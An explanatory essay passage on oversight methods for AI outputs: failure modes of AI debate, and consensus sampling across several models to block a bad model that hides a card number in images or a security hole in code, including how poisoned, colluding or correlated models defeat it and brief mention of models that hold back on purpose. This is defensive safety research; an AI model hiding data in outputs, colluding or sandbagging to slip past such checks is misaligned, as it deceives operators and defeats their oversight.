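Debate has little public record of deployment, so any comparison of how operators respond to its failures is an inference. The flood case at least shows what each description would suggest. An operator that promised the truth would overturn the verdict and probably look for a better judge. One that described the service as a game would ask whether the losing side could have won, and rerun the debate to find out which assumption had failed:

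| What the rerun shows | Assumption that failed | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|
| The loser wins once it has the report on the 1998 flood | The debaters know enough | Give both sides the council's records |
| The loser cites the flood, but the judge ignores it | The judge can check the final step | Replace or retrain the judge |
| The loser knows the statement is false but can't show why | Debaters can find the flaws that matter | Change the protocol or withhold a verdict |
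| The loser had the report but didn't use it | Training has produced strong debaters | Train further, and test for models that hold back |

Replacing the judge is the obvious remedy in only one of these cases. Irving and colleagues' first experiment shows how much the rules can matter when the judge stays the same. Their judge was a small model trained to recognise handwritten digits from a few visible pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels. Its accuracy rose to 74.4% when an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, and to 88.9% when the liar also had to name its false digit in advance.

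An operator who describes debate as a game can blame every wrong verdict on a weak debater or an unmet assumption and never conclude that debate itself is unreliable. Fingerprint examiners claimed a zero error rate for their method by attributing every mistake to the practitioner. To avoid doing the same, the operator would have to count every wrong verdict toward debate's error rate, including those it has explained. It should also correct the council's file whichever assumption failed, though that won't be enough if the model learned from the verdict.

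Researchers have mostly responded to problems with debate by changing the rules. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues) describes work at OpenAI in 2019 that included cross-examination, which makes it harder for a debater to give inconsistent answers. Obfuscated arguments remained a problem, which prover-estimator debate tried to solve. That protocol gives up the protection of cross-examination, so a debater could again use one word in two senses. This history fits the description of debate as a game, but these researchers' job is to design protocols and they had no customers demanding a correction, so they might have worked this way whatever they called debate.

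An earlier version of the paper on prover-estimator debate contained an error in its main theorem because of how it defined stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error and fixed it with a new definition, as the current version explains in a footnote. A footnote is a reasonable way to tell other researchers, but an operator that had used the theorem to sell a service would also have needed to tell its customers.

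## Consensus sampling across AI models

Debate can help only if someone can find the flaw in an output, and some flaws are practically impossible to find by inspection. An AI model could hide a credit card number in an ordinary-looking picture of a horse, or a security hole in a long computer program. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proposes a way to reduce this risk without inspecting the output. The algorithm returns an output only if enough models were reasonably likely to produce it, and otherwise abstains.

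### How the algorithm works

The operator has k models and chooses two numbers: s, the number of models it is counting on to be safe, and R, the maximum number of attempts. The algorithm then follows these steps:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw an output from it.
2. Calculate how likely each of the k models was to produce that output.
3. Accept the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of those figures divided by the average of all k.
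4. If the output fails, try again, and abstain after R failures.

Kalai and colleagues proved that the risk of an unsafe output is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. In a single round, the chance of drawing a particular output is its average probability across all k models. Multiplying by the acceptance probability cancels that average and leaves the average of the output's s lowest probabilities, which is at most the average probability that the s safest models assign to it. Over R rounds, the risk is at most R times as high.

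If two of three models each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing something unsafe, and R is 3, the chance of an unsafe output is at most three in a million, whatever the third model does. The operator doesn't need to know which two models are safe, or even be able to recognise an unsafe output. A bad model can also leak at most log₂(R + 1) bits per answer, which is 2 bits here. A 20-digit card number takes 67 bits, so the model would need at least 34 answers to leak it. These limits apply to each answer separately, so the risk adds up with repeated use.

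### One bad model or a shared flaw

Suppose s is 2, R is 3, and three models can produce only three outputs. Outputs a and b are harmless, and u is unsafe.

| | a | b | u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Model 2 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Model 3 | 0% | 10% | 90% |
| Average of the two lowest | 25% | 25% | 0% |
| Average of all three | 36.7% | 33.3% | 30% |
| Chance of acceptance once drawn | 68% | 75% | 0% |

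Each round has a 50% chance of success (25% for a and 25% for b), so all three rounds fail 12.5% of the time, in which case the system abstains. It never returns u, whereas picking a model at random would return u 30% of the time.

Now suppose that all three models produce a, b and u with probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%. The two lowest probabilities for each output have the same average as all three, so the algorithm accepts the first output it draws and never abstains. It returns u 30% of the time, as often as any of the models would alone. The theorem still holds, but its bound of three times the safest models' risk is 90%, which is too weak to be useful. Kalai and colleagues state that "the approach does not ensure safe outputs".

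The models in the second example agree perfectly, but their agreement is no evidence that u is safe, because they might be copies of one model or have learned the same mistake from the same documents. Condorcet's jury theorem similarly fails when voters make the same errors, and the AAA ratings failed because they underestimated how many mortgages would default together.

Consensus sampling can do worse than picking a model at random. If Model 2 in the first example had the same flaw as Model 3, so that both produced u 90% of the time, the algorithm would return u 74% of the time, compared with 60% for a random pick. Setting s to 1 would prevent this, but the algorithm would abstain 73% of the time.

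In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in real models. They used a related method that builds a response piece by piece from whatever at least three of four models support. When one of the four had been trained on bad medical advice, the method gave 1 bad answer out of 80. With two such models it gave 13, and with three it gave 36. They write that "agreement measures support, not correctness".

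### How much models' errors overlap

Recent measurements suggest that real panels are often closer to the second example than an operator would like. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) covers rough numerical estimates. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had models from four developers solve problems independently. The table also includes Hossain and colleagues' result for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges. It uses the formula for effective sample size to convert each correlation into a number of independent models.

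| Task | Average correlation between different models' errors | Three models are worth about |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.77 | 1.2 independent ones |
| Rough numerical estimates | 0.59 | 1.4 |
| Judging pairs of answers | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Solving problems | 0.47 | 1.5 |

Human forecasters' errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, so three forecasters would be worth about two to two and a half independent ones.

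An average correlation doesn't measure how often models give the *same* wrong answer, which matters most for consensus. Liu measured this and found that it depends heavily on the subject. All four models gave the same wrong answer to 0.4% of problems in one mathematics test, 3% in a graduate science test and 14.3% in a general-knowledge test with ten options per question. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 99.5%, 77% and 70% of the time respectively. Some of the shared science errors came from a common habit, such as giving a quantity in the usual textbook unit when the question required another. Unanimity is therefore good evidence in some subjects, but an operator can't use a figure from mathematics to judge how reliable it is for planning applications.

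Some of the measured overlap comes from the tests themselves. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) traced the largest part of the pattern it found to models' preference for particular answer letters in multiple-choice questions. That preference would matter less for a service that answers in words. But the highest error correlations in the table were for forecasts and numerical estimates, which have no answer letters.

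Using models from different companies barely helped in Hossain and colleagues' tests. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), an auditor from another model family shared no fewer errors with the main judge. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, offer a better way to choose models. They measured how much two models' writing has in common by compressing their responses together, after allowing for which characters each model uses. Among 38 models, the pairs with the least in common had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the pairs with the most. No one has yet tested whether a panel chosen this way makes better decisions.

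### Why abstention is common

Consensus sampling needs models that fail differently but otherwise give similar answers, and these requirements conflict. Models from unrelated developers are less likely to share a hidden flaw, but they are also less likely to produce the same text. If three models always worded the same correct answer differently, they would have no outputs in common, and the algorithm would abstain every time.

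Kalai and colleagues measure overlap by taking, for each output, the lowest probability that any safe model gives it, and adding these up. If two safe models out of three have an overlap of 0.2, the chance of abstention after R rounds is at most 0.9ᴿ. With three rounds, that limit is 73%. Getting it below 10% would take 22 rounds, and the guarantee would then allow 22 times the safe models' average risk instead of three times. Overlap is much easier to get for a verdict of "true" or "false" than for a long report.

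In the paper's own image test, one of three sources hid a card number in its pictures. Over 30 prompts, the algorithm never returned one of those pictures. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one round and on none with four. The test was easy because the two safe sources were the same model, so they overlapped perfectly. With only 30 prompts, the true rate of unsafe pictures could still be as high as 12%.

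In a harder test of the algorithm, Narang and colleagues trained two models to end every response with a joke, but one began its responses with "Eagle:" and the other with "Topaz:". No complete response fit both models, so consensus sampling abstained on all 64 requests, though this was under a strict setting that relies on only one model being safe. When they instead combined the models' predictions piece by piece, 305 of 320 responses kept the joke and none had either prefix.

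### A variant that always answers

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (December 2025) proposes a variant that never abstains. The variant runs the same R rounds but keeps the rejected outputs. If every round fails, it shortlists the outputs that came closest to acceptance. For each of these, it ignores the s lowest probabilities and adds up the rest. It then returns the output with the highest total.

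In the first example, this last step favours the bad model, which gives u a probability of 90%. The variant would answer in the 12.5% of cases where the original abstains, and it would return u about 8% or 10% of the time, depending on how it counts repeated outputs. The original never returns u. The guarantee on risk also gains an extra term, which is the chance that every round fails multiplied by the chance that the fallback then picks something unsafe. This term shrinks as R grows, but it can be large when R is small or the models rarely overlap.

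The paper's simulations show the same trade-off. When unsafe models were in the minority, the original algorithm abstained 72% of the time, returned a safe model's response 20% of the time and returned an unsafe model's response 8% of the time. The variant returned a safe model's response 83% of the time and an unsafe model's response 17% of the time. When the unsafe models colluded, they supplied about 16% of the original algorithm's results and 32% of the variant's.

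The paper reports a fivefold increase in its "safe rate" because it doesn't count abstentions as safe. Kalai and colleagues do count them as safe, and by their measure the variant is about half as safe as the original. Neither measure is obviously wrong. Of the answers the original gave, 28% came from unsafe models, so someone who must act on whatever answer arrives might prefer the variant. A council that can pass the question to a planning officer should prefer the abstention. The paper also describes a compromise that tosses a coin after R failures to decide whether to abstain.

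### If someone sold it as truth-finding

Kalai and colleagues don't market consensus sampling as a way to find the truth, so the effect of marketing it that way is conjecture. Suppose a company sold the council "verdicts that independent AIs agree are true". The council would probably regard a blank verdict as a malfunction and complain. Staff could make blanks rarer by raising R or switching to the variant, but either change would weaken the guarantee. If the brochure had explained that the service gives no answer when its models diverge, the council would know that the blank was intended and that it should check the records itself.

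A company that judged the service by how many questions it answered would also prefer the wrong panel in the two examples, because the panel with the shared flaw answers every question, while the one that blocks a bad model answers 87.5% of the time.

The description would also affect how staff respond to a shared error. Suppose all three models read the developer's survey, which began in 2005, and concluded that the site had never flooded. Staff who believed the brochure would be surprised and might search the algorithm for a bug that isn't there. Staff who knew that the guarantee assumes at least two reliable models would recognise that the assumption had failed and look for what the models had in common. They would then need to give the models better records or replace some of them, since extra rounds can't fix an error that every model makes.

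As with debate, an operator could blame every false verdict on a broken assumption and truthfully say that the algorithm has never failed. The operator should therefore report how often the assumption fails, as well as what the theorem guarantees when the assumption holds.

### What the operator should log

To tell these cases apart afterwards, the operator needs a record of every run:

- the question, the model versions, the documents each model received, and the values of s and R;
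- every output drawn, including rejected ones, with its probability under each model;
- the final answer or abstention, and who received it;
- the correct answer, if anyone later establishes it independently.

If the logged probability of the false flood verdict was 95% for all three models, they probably shared an error. If the algorithm abstained after three differently worded versions of the same answer, the models probably agreed on the substance. A sudden rise in abstentions may mean one model has changed, and a sudden fall may mean the models have become too alike. The operator should store rejected outputs securely because they may contain the hidden material the algorithm blocked.

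A log can also help a system decide when to abstain. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) studied a medical system that draws eight answers from one model. On a standard set of exam questions, 13.4% of its unanimous answers were wrong. They checked whether the eight explanations supported one another, then tested whether the model changed its answer when shown evidence against it. When the system kept only the roughly 55% of unanimous answers that did best on these checks, its error rate fell to 9.0%. The gain was modest given how many answers were withheld, but the votes alone could not have separated the right answers from the wrong ones.

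Logs alone cannot reveal an error that the models share, so the operator still has to check a random sample of accepted answers, including those on which every model agreed, against independent records.
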